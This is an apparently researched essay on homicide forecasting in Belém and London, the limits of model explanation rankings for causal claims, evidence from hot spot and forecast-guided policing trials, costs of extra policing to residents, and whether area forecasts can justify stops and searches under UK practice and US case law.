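Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 21 of 25 data scientists said they had often run into this.

The experts agreed with one another even less, with an average correlation of 0.04, which Ribeiro Filho and colleagues attribute to the experts' different careers. Pairs varied widely. Experts 1 and 4 had a correlation of −0.70, while expert 1's correlations with two others were reported as 0.88 and 0.99 (the published lists give 0.75 and 0.89). These figures cover only the inputs that both experts in a pair had chosen, sometimes as few as five, so they don't measure disagreement about which inputs belonged on the list.

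Of the 36 pairings of a method with an expert, five had a correlation above 0.4. Only two, both involving CIU, were statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, about as many as chance alone would produce. This is weak support for the researchers' view that CIU is the most suitable method for explaining the model.

The headline figures come from a looser comparison that ignores the order of the inputs. The methods' six top-ten lists contained 21 different inputs and the experts' lists contained 16, with 12 in common. The reported agreement of 48% is those 12 as a share of the 25 inputs that appeared in any of the lists. The researchers also count 75% of the experts' expectations as met, because 12 of the experts' 16 inputs appeared in the methods' lists.

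Chance would produce much of this overlap. Any 21 inputs drawn at random from the 35 would include about 60% of the experts' 16 choices on average, and at least 12 of them about 9% of the time. Pooling six lists also makes a match easy, because an expert's choice counts as matched even if only one method lists it, in tenth place. On average, one method and one expert shared 4.3 of their ten choices, compared with 2.9 for two random lists.

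### What agreement would show

Even perfect agreement between the experts and the model would be weak evidence about the causes of homicide, because both learned from the same source. The office that nominated the experts also supplied the police reports, and some of the experts worked with that data. Violent partners whom nobody reports are missing from the model's data, and police officers usually don't know about them either.

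The form also limited the experts to the model's 35 inputs, which a public security specialist had selected, so none of them could name guns, unemployment or a feud between gangs. Nobody asked residents or victims' groups, who might have known about threats that were never reported to the police. The experts' choices are opinions that also need testing, but Ribeiro Filho and colleagues decline to question them and treat them as the ideal explanation.

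A ranking that matches expectations can still be persuasive. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers imaginary cases, such as a stabbing, in which a mock AI system recommended where to intercept fleeing suspects. On a scale from 1 to 7, officers' average trust in unexplained advice was 5.26 when it fitted their professional judgement and 4.73 when it didn't. Explanations raised the lower score to 4.98 and left the higher one unchanged, an overall effect too small to distinguish from chance. A commander will probably accept a list with threats at the top if he already believes that threats lead to killings, but the list is unlikely to change his mind if he doesn't.

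### Predicting, causing and preventing

A reader who sees threats at the top of the list could draw three different conclusions:

- Threats help to predict homicide.
- Threats cause homicide.
- Acting on threats would reduce homicide.

The rankings show which crime counts help predict killings, but not what causes them. Five of the six methods rank traffic damage in their top ten, though nobody thinks it leads to murder. It probably indicates how many people live in or pass through a neighbourhood, which the table doesn't record. Busier places have more collisions and more killings. The number of people may also partly explain why threats rank high.

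One hidden event could also raise both threats and killings. Suppose that in an invented city, two armed groups are fighting over territory in 100 of 200 neighbourhood-months. The dispute causes both threats and killings, but the threats have no effect on whether anyone dies.

| | Months with many threats | Followed by a homicide | Months with few threats | Followed by a homicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
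| Dispute | 80 | 56 (70%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| No dispute | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All months | 100 | 60 (60%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |

A homicide is twice as likely after a month with many threats, so a random forest would rely heavily on threats and its forecasts would be useful. If the city prosecuted everyone who made a threat, and every month then had few threats, someone who read the forecast as a causal claim would expect a homicide to follow 30% of the 200 months, or 60 instead of 90. The number would still be 90 because the groups would still be fighting, whereas ending the dispute would reduce it to 40.

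The Belém data has no column for disputes between armed groups, so the random forest could rank threats as the top predictor whether they lead to killings or only accompany a gang war.

Either the second or the third conclusion can also be true without the other. Threats might cause killings while the police response has no effect or provokes revenge. Even if threats do not cause killings, an officer who follows up a report might seize a gun that someone would have used. If victims saw that reporting helped, they would report more threats, and the model's forecast would rise while killings fell.

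SHAP's lead author, Scott Lundberg, warned against this kind of misreading in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article he wrote with Dillon, LaRiviere and others. They simulated a software company's customers and trained a model to predict who would renew a subscription. Because they had written the rules that produced the data, they knew the true effect of every input. The model associated reporting more bugs with a higher chance of renewal, although reporting a bug had no effect and encountering one made renewal less likely. Customers who needed the product used it more, reported more bugs and renewed anyway. Advertising also had no effect, but it was among the model's three most important inputs because the company had spent more on customers who were already heavy users.

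An input can even rank highly when it is unrelated to the outcome. Belém's count of drug trafficking depends on how much dealing there is and how often police search people, while its count of disobedience (refusing an official's order) may depend mainly on searches. Suppose two neighbourhoods each record 20 trafficking cases, but the first has 4 cases of disobedience and the second has 16. The first probably has more dealing, since fewer searches turned up as many cases. A model could therefore use disobedience to correct the trafficking count, even if searches had nothing to do with homicide. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls such an input a suppressor variable and lists SHAP among the popular methods that give importance to them.

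### What a causal claim needs

To learn whether threats lead to killings, researchers could check in individual cases how often the killer had threatened the victim. They can't learn this from monthly counts, because the person threatened in March may have no connection with the person killed in April. Case files often wouldn't identify the killer either. *The (In)effectiveness of the Police Investigation*, a study of intentional homicides in Belém, found that police had identified a suspect in only 22.76% of them. The solved cases may also be unrepresentative, since a killing by a known partner is probably easier to solve than one by a hired gunman.

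Researchers would also have to rule out other explanations. If the city recorded gang disputes, they could compare months with many threats to months with few within each row of the invented table, and would find no difference in killings. Dillon and colleagues describe double machine learning, a version of this comparison for many inputs. It predicts the suspected cause and the outcome from the other factors, then tests whether the errors in the two predictions are related. In their simulation, it correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewals. But it got the effect of discounts badly wrong, because the company gave larger discounts to customers who needed the product less, and the data had no measure of need. An unrecorded gang dispute would cause the same problem in Belém.

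Adjusting for too many variables is also a mistake. If robberies lead to threats of revenge, which lead to killings, an analyst who holds threats constant will miss the killings that robberies cause in this way.

The most direct test of the third conclusion is an experiment. A city could choose half its neighbourhoods at random, send a mediator whenever someone there reports a threat, and after a year compare killings in the two halves. Homicide is rare, so a real effect would be hard to detect. If the city had 56 neighbourhoods and 27% of neighbourhood-months were followed by a month with a homicide, about the rate in Belém in 2022, a programme that prevented a quarter of those homicide months would produce a statistically significant result only about half the time. Including more years or more cities would improve the chance of detecting an effect.

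If a city can't randomise where it sends mediators, it may be able to use its own rules to estimate their effect. Suppose it sends them only where the forecast is above 50%. Neighbourhoods at 49% and 51% are nearly alike apart from the mediators, so a sudden difference in killings at the cut-off would suggest that mediators have an effect. Dillon and colleagues list this design, called regression discontinuity, among those that can sometimes replace an experiment. It would provide little evidence about neighbourhoods far from the cut-off.

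### What rankings are good for

A ranking is useful for finding faults in a model. Three methods ranked "other atypical facts", a catch-all category, high, and Eli5 put it fourth. An analyst should read some of the reports in this category. They might reflect one police station's filing habits, or they might include deaths that officers had not yet classified, in which case the model would be using unrecorded homicides to forecast recorded ones. The high rank of traffic damage is a reason to add population to the table and see whether the forecasts improve.

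Rankings can also show whether a model has learned chance patterns or gone out of date. According to scikit-learn, inputs that matter on the training data but not on new data may be a sign of overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training data. If threats fell from first place to tenth on a later year's records, their link with homicide would probably have changed, and the city should check the forecasts before relying on them.

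The most important inputs to look for are those that depend on police patrols. Of the four in the Belém table, drug trafficking reached the top ten in four of the six methods and ranked as high as fifth. Contempt, disobedience and receiving stolen goods reached none of the top tens, so the city could probably drop them with little loss of accuracy. Because related inputs can make one another look less important, an analyst should confirm this by removing all three at once and retraining the forest. Dropping drug trafficking might reduce accuracy more.

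## Does sending more police to the forecast areas save lives, and what does it cost residents?

The number of lives saved is the number of killings that would otherwise happen in the flagged areas, multiplied by the share that the police response prevents. If police in Belém had chosen five neighbourhoods from a map of 2020's killings, they would have covered 70 of the killings in 2021. A perfect forecast would have covered 79. If extra patrols prevented 10% of killings in the areas they covered, using the map would have saved 7 lives and using a perfect forecast 7.9. If patrols prevented 20%, using the map would have saved 14, so doubling the patrols' effect would have saved far more lives than perfecting the forecast.

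### What extra policing does at a hot spot

Most of the evidence on sending more police comes from studies of hot spot policing. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies, 27 of them randomized, that compared hot spots under extra policing with similar places under routine policing. Of the 78 tests in these studies, 62 found a noteworthy drop in crime or disorder.

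The typical drop was small. Because the studies measured different things, Braga and colleagues divided the difference between the two groups of places by the standard deviation, which gave an average of 0.132. If results in both groups follow a bell curve, a random hot spot with extra policing will do better than a random one without it about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the policing has no effect.

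The average also depends on which studies go into it.

| Tests included | Average effect |
|---|---|
| All 73 with enough data | 0.132 |
| Randomised trials | 0.109 |
| Other designs | 0.171 |
| Journal articles | 0.200 |
| Reports, theses and working papers | 0.060 |
| Tests of violent crime | 0.102 |
| Tests of drug offences | 0.244 |

Journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect, which may explain why the average effect in journal articles is more than three times the average in other sources. After adding 11 studies that appeared to be missing, Braga and colleagues got an average of 0.103, close to the figure for randomised trials. About 0.1 is therefore a fairer summary than 0.132. Braga declares that he ran some of the trials, so he had a reason to hope for a larger number.

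All the studies relied on official records, and patrols can raise or lower the amount of crime that gets recorded. In Flint, Michigan, recorded violence rose by 18% during a programme of heavy patrols and traffic enforcement. The patrols may have failed, or officers may have recorded violence that nobody would otherwise have reported.

In 29 of the 40 tests that measured crime next to the hot spots, it tended to fall there too, which is evidence against the common objection that criminals simply move around the corner. But in one of the largest trials, on 1,919 street segments in Bogotá, property crime rose more on nearby streets than it fell on the patrolled ones. Most tests measured crime only a few blocks away, so they would have missed offenders who moved across town.

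### Neighbourhoods are larger than hot spots, and killings are rare

The R Street Institute calls predictive policing, at its most disciplined, a natural extension of hot spot policing, which is reasonable for forecasts of very small places. *The Helicopter Pilot*, a Swedish study of policing from the air, describes a hot spot as a street segment or block face that an observer can see from one point. A neighbourhood forecast like Belém's covers a much larger area, and Braga and colleagues excluded programmes that did not focus on specific places within a neighbourhood.

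The difference in size matters because patrol time is limited. In a Pittsburgh trial, officers spent about 35 minutes a day in each hot spot, a square 500 feet on a side. A neighbourhood of one square kilometre contains 43 such squares. If a commander spread one square's patrol time evenly over the whole neighbourhood, each square would get less than a minute a day.

A trial of extra police patrols in Dallas covered 1,006 hot spots in 232 police beats. Crime fell by 21% at the hot spots with extra patrols, but there was no significant difference for the beats as a whole. A city with a neighbourhood forecast would therefore still need a map of the hot spots inside each flagged neighbourhood, and the map might contribute more than the forecast to any reduction in crime.

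Very few of the tests measured killings. The trial closest to policing by homicide forecast took place in Trinidad and Tobago, where 20 of 40 police districts, chosen at random, received extra patrols at their hot spots for three months. Murders and shootings together fell significantly, but this result doesn't show how much murders alone fell. In Newark, heavy patrols along one violent corridor reduced aggravated assaults by 61%, but the drop in murders was small enough to be due to chance.

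Larger trials of the same kind would not easily show whether extra patrols prevent killings. In Pittsburgh, the hot spots without extra patrols had 95 serious violent crimes in a year. If the mix of crimes there was the same as in the whole city, two or three of the 95 were killings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter drop in killings, a trial would need about 220 killings in its comparison group, which would take roughly 90 years in a trial the size of Pittsburgh's. Researchers must therefore infer the effect on killings from the effect on assaults and robberies, which assumes that patrols reduce all of these crimes by a similar proportion.

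### Three trials of forecasts

Three American cities have tested patrols guided by forecasts in randomised trials.

| | Shreveport | Philadelphia | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 7 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| Unit of forecast | 400-foot square | 500-foot square | 500-foot square |
| What chance decided | Which 3 of 6 districts used forecasts | Which of 4 approaches each of 20 districts used | Which half of each of 6 police zones got patrols first |
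| Comparison | Extra operations at ordinary hot spots | Ordinary policing | Forecast hot spots that police weren't told about |
| Result | No significant difference in property crime | Property crime down 31% with marked patrols, no significant change in violence | Serious violent crime down 25% |

Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood evaluated the Shreveport trial for RAND in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). Each month, a regression model estimated the chance of a property crime in each square, and officers' maps showed squares above 40% in orange or red. The three comparison districts ran similar operations but chose places where crimes had already clustered. Of the three cities, only Shreveport compared a forecast with an ordinary crime map, and RAND found no statistical evidence that the forecast reduced crime more than the map did.

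RAND warns that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, because it had only six districts and their crime counts varied a lot. The three forecast districts also used their maps differently. Two of them, under one command, had patrol cars that did not answer routine calls and a sergeant who only supervised the programme. Officers there stopped people for breaking local ordinances and asked them about property crime. In the first four months, property crime in these two districts fell by 35% compared with their control districts. In the third district, the cars also answered calls, officers concentrated on drugs and truancy, and property crime did not change significantly.

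All three districts had the same kind of forecast, so the difference between them probably came from how police responded to it. The two districts under the more active command used about 2,030 officer hours each, compared with 1,170 in the third. Across the programme, monthly hours fell by more than 60% from the start of the trial to the end, and the early gain disappeared. RAND could not tell whether the tactics, the hours or chance had produced that gain.

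RAND also questioned whether police need a forecast map at all when a traditional map of past crimes is available. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), which paid for the trial, says that in a better test both groups would use the same tactics and effort, and researchers would check whether the two kinds of map send officers to different places. If they don't, a trial can't find a difference between them.

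According to Braga and colleagues, Philadelphia's software picked three squares in each of the city's 20 police districts. Some districts sent marked patrols to the squares, some unmarked patrols, and some only told officers where the squares were. Only the marked patrols reduced property crime. No approach changed violent crime significantly, but the trial was too small to show much about violence. If the districts were divided evenly, each approach covered 15 squares for three months. At the rate of Pittsburgh's unpatrolled hot spots, 15 squares would have about ten serious violent crimes in that time. Officers also had trouble getting into the software.

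**Pittsburgh.** In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill targeted homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, excluding domestic incidents. They split each of the city's six police zones in half and alternated patrols between the halves from week to week. For the half whose turn it was, the police received a list of six squares forecast to be hot spots, 36 across the city. The researchers drew up the same kind of list for the other half but did not share it with the police. Officers visited the listed squares when they had no calls to answer, and the department told them to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement.

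The patrolled hot spots had 71 serious violent crimes over the year and the others had 95. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in 16. The stronger evidence is that crime was lower where officers made more visits, a pattern that chance would very rarely produce. The researchers found no link between the number of visits a hot spot received and its violence in weeks without patrols, which suggests that the pattern didn't arise because officers visited calmer hot spots more often.

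Only foot patrols had a measurable effect. Car patrols, which the researchers expected to last about five minutes rather than 15, made no significant difference. These results therefore don't support responding to a forecast by having cars drive through the flagged area.

The trial is better evidence for patrols than for sophisticated forecasting. The researchers found chronic hot spots with a simple average of each square's violent crime over the past 12 months, and temporary ones with a neural network trained on crime reports and emergency calls. Squares chosen by the simple average accounted for 19 of the 24 prevented crimes. The neural network's squares had 10 crimes with patrols and 15 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the researchers' earlier test of ten forecasting methods on past data, the simple average had also captured the most violent crime in the 3%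 of the city's area it ranked highest.

The neural network's one advantage was that it spread patrols more widely. Temporary hot spots covered 9% of the city over the year, compared with 1.8% for chronic ones. The researchers counted this as a gain in fairness because more neighbourhoods shared the protection. But those neighbourhoods also received the extra police attention, which is a benefit only if officers behave as they did in this trial.

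The 24 prevented crimes were 1.6% of the city's serious violence. The researchers valued preventing them at $3.4 million, or about $142,000 per crime, while the patrols cost less than $300,000. The per-crime figure is an average for crimes ranging from robbery to homicide, so the true saving depends heavily on whether the 24 included a homicide.

### Dividing patrols between dangerous and safe areas

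A police force that has ranked its areas by risk has to decide how many of them to patrol. Harinam and Sherman worked out how to divide patrol visits among London's 4,835 small areas, using the five risk levels based on earlier stabbings. They assumed that the police could make 1,000 visits a day, each lasting 15 minutes, or 10,000 in ten days. They gave each risk level a share of the visits equal to its share of the year's knife killings, and split those visits equally among its areas.

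| Yearly risk of a knife killing | Areas | Share of killings | Visits in ten days | Visits per area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 41 | 6% | 600 | 14.6 |
| 9% | 35 | 3% | 300 | 8.6 |
| 4% | 714 | 31% | 3,100 | 4.3 |
| 2% | 1,258 | 29% | 2,900 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 2,787 | 31% | 3,100 | 1.1 |

The formula allocates visits in proportion to each area's risk. With 10,000 visits and 97 killings, there are about 103 visits for each killing, so an area with a 1% risk gets about one visit and an area with a 15% risk gets about 15.

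Even so, most visits go to low-risk areas because there are so many of them. The two lowest risk levels contain 84% of London's areas and had 58 of the 97 killings. Harinam and Sherman say these areas get half of the visits, but the figures in their table add up to 6,000 of the 10,000.

Whether one visit every nine days protects anyone depends on how long its effect lasts. The Pittsburgh researchers cite studies in which the effect lasted only an hour or two after officers left, which would protect a 1% area about 1% of the time. Harinam and Sherman cite an experiment in which a single 15-minute visit deterred crime for up to four days, which could protect the same area more than 40% of the time. The formula is sensible if the longer estimate is right, but most of its visits are wasted if the shorter one is.

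Harinam and Sherman also consider patrolling only the 76 areas with a risk above 5%. Each would get about 13 visits a day instead of about one. But only nine of the 97 killings happened there, so preventing a quarter of those nine would save about two lives a year. They cite an earlier trial in Philadelphia, where foot patrols reduced violence only in places where it was above a certain level. If killings follow the same pattern, patrols would save a few lives in the 76 areas and none in the rest.

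The formula also treats a visit as equally good for residents everywhere. Of every 100 areas with a 1% risk, about 99 will have no knife killing in the year, so almost everyone there who meets an officer because of the formula lives in an area where there was no killing to prevent. A brief conversation does these residents little harm, but a search or an arrest does much more.

### Arrests, trust and other costs to residents

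The best estimates of how extra officers affect a city come from Chalfin and colleagues, who studied 242 large American cities between 1981 and 2018. The effect is hard to measure because official counts of officers contain errors and cities may hire more officers when crime rises. In one method, the researchers corrected the errors with a second count of officers from the Census Bureau. In the other, they used federal hiring grants, whose timing should have little to do with local crime. The table gives the effect of one additional officer on annual figures under each method.

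| | Second count of officers | Federal hiring grants |
|---|---|---|
| Homicides prevented | 0.058 | 0.103 |
| Officers needed to prevent one homicide | 17 | 10 |
| Extra low-level arrests | 7.1 | 22.0 |
| Extra low-level arrests per homicide prevented | 123 | 214 |
| Homicides prevented per million Black residents | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Homicides prevented per million White residents | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Extra low-level arrests per million Black residents | 6.6 | 28.0 |
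| Extra low-level arrests per million White residents | 5.5 | 16.6 |

Low-level arrests include those for drug possession, drinking in public and disorderly conduct. Each officer costs $158,000 a year, so saving a life by hiring more officers costs between $1.6 million and $2.7 million. American economists usually value a life at $7 million or more. Judged only by that comparison, hiring officers is a good use of money.

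Black residents get more of the protection and more of the arrests. The racial gap in low-level arrests overall could be due to chance under either method. The gap is clearer for drug possession and liquor offences, where the increase per resident was 2.5 to 3 times as large for Black people. The arrest data count most Hispanic people as White, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

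Each additional officer, however, reduced arrests for serious crimes by between 1 and 1.6 a year, and the reduction per resident was four to six times as large for Black people. Since serious crime also fell, Chalfin and colleagues conclude that larger forces prevent it mainly by deterring people rather than by locking them up.

The low-level arrests harm residents in ways that the price of an officer leaves out. Chalfin and colleagues cite research linking such arrests to lost jobs and, through time in jail, to further crime. They also estimate that each homicide prevented by adding police comes with 7 to 10 incidents in which police use force, 4 or 5 of them against a Black person. They base this on a finding that officers use force in 2.5% of arrests. Applying that rate to the extra low-level arrests alone gives only three to five incidents per homicide prevented, so their estimate may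 be too high.

These estimates cover all police work across a city, so they are only a rough guide to patrols that follow a forecast. The Pittsburgh patrols took about 7,750 hours, a working year for four or five officers. At the rates in the table, that many officers would have added between 30 and 100 low-level arrests. Pittsburgh's officers made four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols and the half hour after each, two for minor drug offences and two after emergency calls about domestic disturbances. The department's instructions therefore probably mattered more than the number of officers. However, its analysts counted only arrests, so the trial can't show how often officers stopped or questioned residents.

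In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic mix of people arrested by patrols with and without forecasts. This is good evidence that the forecasts did not make the mix worse. But both sets of patrols could have fallen too heavily on one group, and the comparison would not detect that. It also leaves out stops that did not end in an arrest.

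Patrols can also reduce residents' trust in the police. Only seven of the 65 studies in Braga and colleagues' review looked at relations between police and residents, and most found no harm. The clearest warning comes from St Louis County, Missouri, where researchers surveyed residents of hot spots before and after a five-month trial. Compared with the control areas, residents' trust and sense of fair treatment dropped in the short term where police had simply added patrols, but not where officers had worked with residents and other agencies on specific problems. Later, residents under both approaches were more willing to cooperate with the police than before.

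More aggressive tactics are riskier. The Pittsburgh researchers cite evidence that frequent stops and arrests for minor offences damage residents' health and their relations with police. In Philadelphia, a crackdown on drug corners led to so many arrests that it strained the courts, and more defendants became fugitives. Violent crime fell at those corners, so the programme would have looked successful in a study that measured only crime.

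Enforcement may nevertheless be part of what prevents shootings. A trial in St Louis assigned eight gun-crime hot spots to extra patrols in which officers also made stops, checks and other contacts on their own initiative, and another eight to extra patrols without these contacts. Gun assaults fell only in the first group. But the second group received hardly more policing than the control hot spots, so the trial was a weak test of whether patrols alone would work. Results from Pittsburgh suggest that patrols alone can work, at least for violent crime as a whole.

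### Over-policing and under-protection

In neighbourhoods with many killings, some residents ask for more police activity. Others have been stopped repeatedly for trivial reasons and want less. The two complaints are compatible, because police can stop people needlessly and still do too little to protect them.

In the American cities that Chalfin and colleagues studied, Black residents were about four times as likely as White residents to be killed. Police identified a suspect in 63.5% of killings of Black victims and 70.3% of killings of White victims. Adding officers did not measurably improve either rate, but it did lead to more arrests for drugs and drinking. The average city made about 240 low-level arrests for every homicide.

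In the 2020 working-paper version of the study, Chalfin and colleagues also reported that cities with large Black populations do not share equally in the benefits of a larger police force. This finding is weaker evidence than the rest because the published article's abstract omits it.

In Belém, police identified a suspect in fewer than a quarter of the killings that one study examined. Police there could use a homicide forecast to send detectives rather than patrols to the highest-ranked neighbourhoods. An unsolved killing leaves the killer free and gives the victim's friends a reason to take revenge, so solving it might prevent another. None of the trials above tested this. The American evidence suggests that hiring more officers does not raise the share of solved cases unless the department assigns them to investigations.

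A city can check for both problems by comparing neighbourhoods on the number of low-level arrests per serious violent crime and the share of killings solved. A neighbourhood with many such arrests and few killings solved has both problems, and more patrols of the usual kind would probably increase low-level arrests without solving more killings.

### Responses other than patrol

A forecast only identifies a place, so a city can respond with something other than patrols. One alternative is problem-oriented policing, in which officers work out why crime keeps happening at a place and try to change the cause, for example by getting a landlord to secure an empty building. In Braga and colleagues' review, its average effect was 0.164, compared with 0.108 for programmes that only increased patrols and enforcement.

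Individual trials were less consistent. In Jacksonville, Florida, problem-oriented policing reduced street violence by 33% at hot spots, although some of the violence moved nearby. Heavy patrols had no significant effect. In a Philadelphia trial at 81 hot spots, neither problem-oriented policing nor foot patrols reduced violence significantly, partly because supervisors kept calling officers away. Focusing on known repeat offenders in the same trial cut violent crime by 42%, but this requires information about individuals, which a neighbourhood forecast does not contain.

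Cities can also try to reduce crime by improving the places where it happens. Chalfin and colleagues list street lighting, trees and the repair of vacant lots among the alternatives to policing with promising evidence. Some of that evidence comes from randomised trials, including a trial of street lighting in New York and a citywide trial of restoring derelict land. The Bogotá trial sent municipal services to tackle disorder on some of its hot spots. Streets that received both the services and extra patrols had less crime than the control streets, but the difference was only marginally significant. The services made almost no visible improvement, so the trial was a weak test of whether cleaner streets reduce crime.

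These measures don't need a monthly forecast, which is useful only for a response that can move every month. A city takes months to install lamps or clear a lot, and the changes last for years, so it needs to know which streets are dangerous year after year. A map of past violence identifies those streets about as well as a model does.

Violence interruption is one such response. Outreach workers, often people who know the neighbourhood's armed groups, try to settle disputes before anyone shoots. They can cover a whole neighbourhood because they look for particular quarrels instead of watching a street corner. Most of the crime scholars the Council on Criminal Justice consulted gave such programmes some credit for the recent fall in American homicide, but their votes don't show how many killings a team prevents.

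Trials support other social programmes that don't depend on forecasting where homicides will happen. Chalfin and colleagues mention summer jobs for disadvantaged teenagers and cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to slow down and reconsider in a tense situation. They add that such programmes are often hard to expand. A city could use a neighbourhood forecast to decide where to recruit participants. If the forecast were wrong, some summer jobs would go to teenagers in a calmer neighbourhood.

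## Can a neighbourhood forecast justify stopping or searching a person?

In London, each of the 41 areas with the most stabbings had about a 15% chance of a knife killing in the following year. An average area has 1,722 residents. Suppose each killing is committed by one person who lives in the area where it happens. A resident picked at random would then have about a 1 in 11,500 chance (0.15 / 1,722) of committing a knife killing that year. Some killers come from elsewhere, so the real chance is lower.

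In an area with a 1% risk, the same calculation gives about 1 in 172,000. The forecast is therefore informative, since residents of the high-risk area are 15 times as likely to kill. But an officer who stops a man because "this is a 15% area" mistakes the area's risk for the man's, an error that statisticians call the ecological fallacy. The officer is treating a forecast about a place as a forecast about a person, and EU law partly bans forecasts about people.

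Looking only at young men doesn't help much. If an area has 150 of them and they commit every killing, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone, and police would be choosing whom to stop by age and sex. A random resident is also as likely to be killed as to kill, so the forecast gives police as much reason to protect residents as to suspect them.

However, police usually search people for weapons, and the argument for targeted searches depends on the fact that far more people carry knives than kill with them.

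### The case for searching in a few places

*Met Police could predict where London knife attacks will happen next* (Drury, 2019) quotes Lawrence Sherman, a co-author of the London study, who names "localised use of stop-and-search" as one possible response to a forecast. The study explains the reasoning with a 1980 proposal by two Harvard criminologists that police could deter people from carrying weapons more easily than from deciding to kill. Someone who leaves his knife at home for fear of arrest can't use it when a quarrel starts.

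Massey et al. cite American field tests in Kansas City, Indianapolis, Pittsburgh and St Louis, in which gun violence fell where police targeted gun carrying. They also cite a 2006 review of most of this work, in which every test found a decline in criminal weapon use. They complain that the British debate has overlooked how narrowly these tests concentrated the searches. By their argument, police could use a forecast to see where searches might do some good and spare people in the rest of the city from being searched.

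The tests are weaker support for searches than they look. They combined searches with extra patrols, so the patrols may have caused much of the effect. The tests also concerned guns rather than knives, and Sherman ran the Kansas City one himself. The St Louis trial could not show whether patrols would have worked without stops. Pittsburgh's later foot patrols reduced serious violence with hardly any arrests.

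### How often searches find a weapon

In the year to March 2025, police in England and Wales made 528,582 searches and found a weapon in 3% of them, according to the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2025). Most searches were for drugs. When officers were looking for an offensive weapon, they found one in 12.3% of searches. The table compares searches that need suspicion with two kinds that don't. An outcome, such as an arrest, is "linked" if it relates to the reason for the search.

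| Type of search | Needs suspicion of the person? | Linked outcome | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | Yes | 13.9% | 77.9% |
| Offensive weapons | Yes | 12.1% | 80.3% |
| Section 60 (anyone in a designated area) | No | 3.1% | 90.3% |
| Serious violence reduction order (a named person with a conviction involving a weapon) | No | 1.7% | 91.8% |

Searches based on suspicion of a particular person have linked outcomes about four times as often as searches based on presence in a designated area. The comparison is rough because the searches happen in different places and police forces record what they find differently.

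Suppose police made five searches a day in each of London's 41 top areas. That would be about 75,000 searches a year, 13 times as many as all the section 60 searches in England and Wales. It would also be slightly more than one search per resident of those areas, and since officers rarely search pensioners, they would search many young men several times. At the section 60 rate, about 72,500 of the searches would have no linked outcome.

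The 41 areas had 310 non-fatal stabbings in the first year of the study and six killings in the second. If the searches prevented a quarter of each, they would save one or two lives and prevent about 78 non-fatal stabbings, or one for every 950 searches. The figure of a quarter is invented, and the case for the searches depends on it. If the true effect were zero, residents would be searched just as often with no benefit.

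Supporters can reply that a low find rate is a sign of success, because people who expect to be searched stop carrying. The last row of the table is consistent with this, since people under these orders know that police can search them at any time. But the find rate would also be low if police were searching people who would not have been carrying anyway. Only a comparison of violence in areas with and without searches can show which explanation is right.

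StopWatch UK, a campaign group, makes a different objection in *November 2026* (2026). It sent information requests to police forces about the weeks when they would usually run their knife crime campaign, and reports that 96% of the weapons recovered came from surrender bins. This undermines claims based on the number of weapons seized, but it is weak evidence about violence, because a knife in a bin may have come from a kitchen drawer.

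Police searched Black people under section 60 at 8.8 times the rate for White people, compared with 4.9 times for all searches. These rates use resident populations, so they can mislead where many people on the street are visitors, and the designated areas may have more Black residents than average. But police can search anyone in a designated area without suspecting them of anything, so the choice of area largely determines which groups are searched most. Arrests followed 4.2% of section 60 searches of Black people and 3.2% of searches of White people, a small gap based on 202 arrests in total.

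### A "high-crime area" in American law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer may briefly stop someone if the officer reasonably suspects criminal activity and can state the grounds for that suspicion. A pat-down is allowed only if the officer reasonably believes the person is armed and dangerous.

In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that presence in a high-crime area is not enough to justify a stop, but that officers may weigh it with other facts. Sam Wardlow ran when he saw a line of police cars in a part of Chicago known for heavy drug dealing, and the officers who caught him found a handgun. The Court ruled five to four that running away unprovoked in such an area was enough to justify the stop. The dissenters pointed out that innocent people also run from the police, especially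 where they have reason to fear them.

Some invented numbers show why the rule makes sense. Suppose 1 in 100 people on the street carries an illegal knife in a calm area, and 3 in 100 in a flagged one. A search based on the flag alone would find a knife 3% of the time. Suppose an officer then sees the outline of a blade under a jacket, which is 50 times as common among carriers as among other people. The chance of a knife rises to 34% in the calm area and 61% in the flagged one. If the officer sees only a man running away, and running is three times as common among carriers, the chance in the flagged area is about 8%. The area matters when there is already good evidence about the person, but it can't make up for weak evidence.

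A software forecast could serve as evidence that an area is high-crime, but it would add less than it seems to, because an officer who cites both the forecast and his knowledge of past shootings may be counting the same police records twice. The crime being forecast also has to match the crime the officer suspects. A homicide forecast is a poor reason to suspect someone of carrying drugs, and suspected drug possession is the reason for about 60% of suspicion-based searches in England and Wales.

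### What the judges disagreed about in *Curry*

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four nearby states, decided *United States v. Curry* in 2020. In September 2017, four officers were patrolling a public housing community in Richmond, Virginia, because six shootings and two homicides had occurred there in three months. At about nine in the evening they heard gunshots, and about 35 seconds later they reached a dark field where five to eight men were walking away from where the shots seemed to come from. The officers had no description of a suspect. As Johnson (2021) notes, they approached some of the men but not others.

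One officer told Billy Curry to raise his hands and lift his shirt. After a struggle, the officers found a revolver on the ground. Prosecutors conceded that the officers had no particular suspicion of Curry, but argued that the emergency justified the stop. The court rejected this argument by nine votes to six, so prosecutors could not use the gun as evidence. The majority accepted that police had sometimes lawfully stopped people without suspicion just after a known crime, but only where they had isolated a particular area or group and kept the searches minimal.

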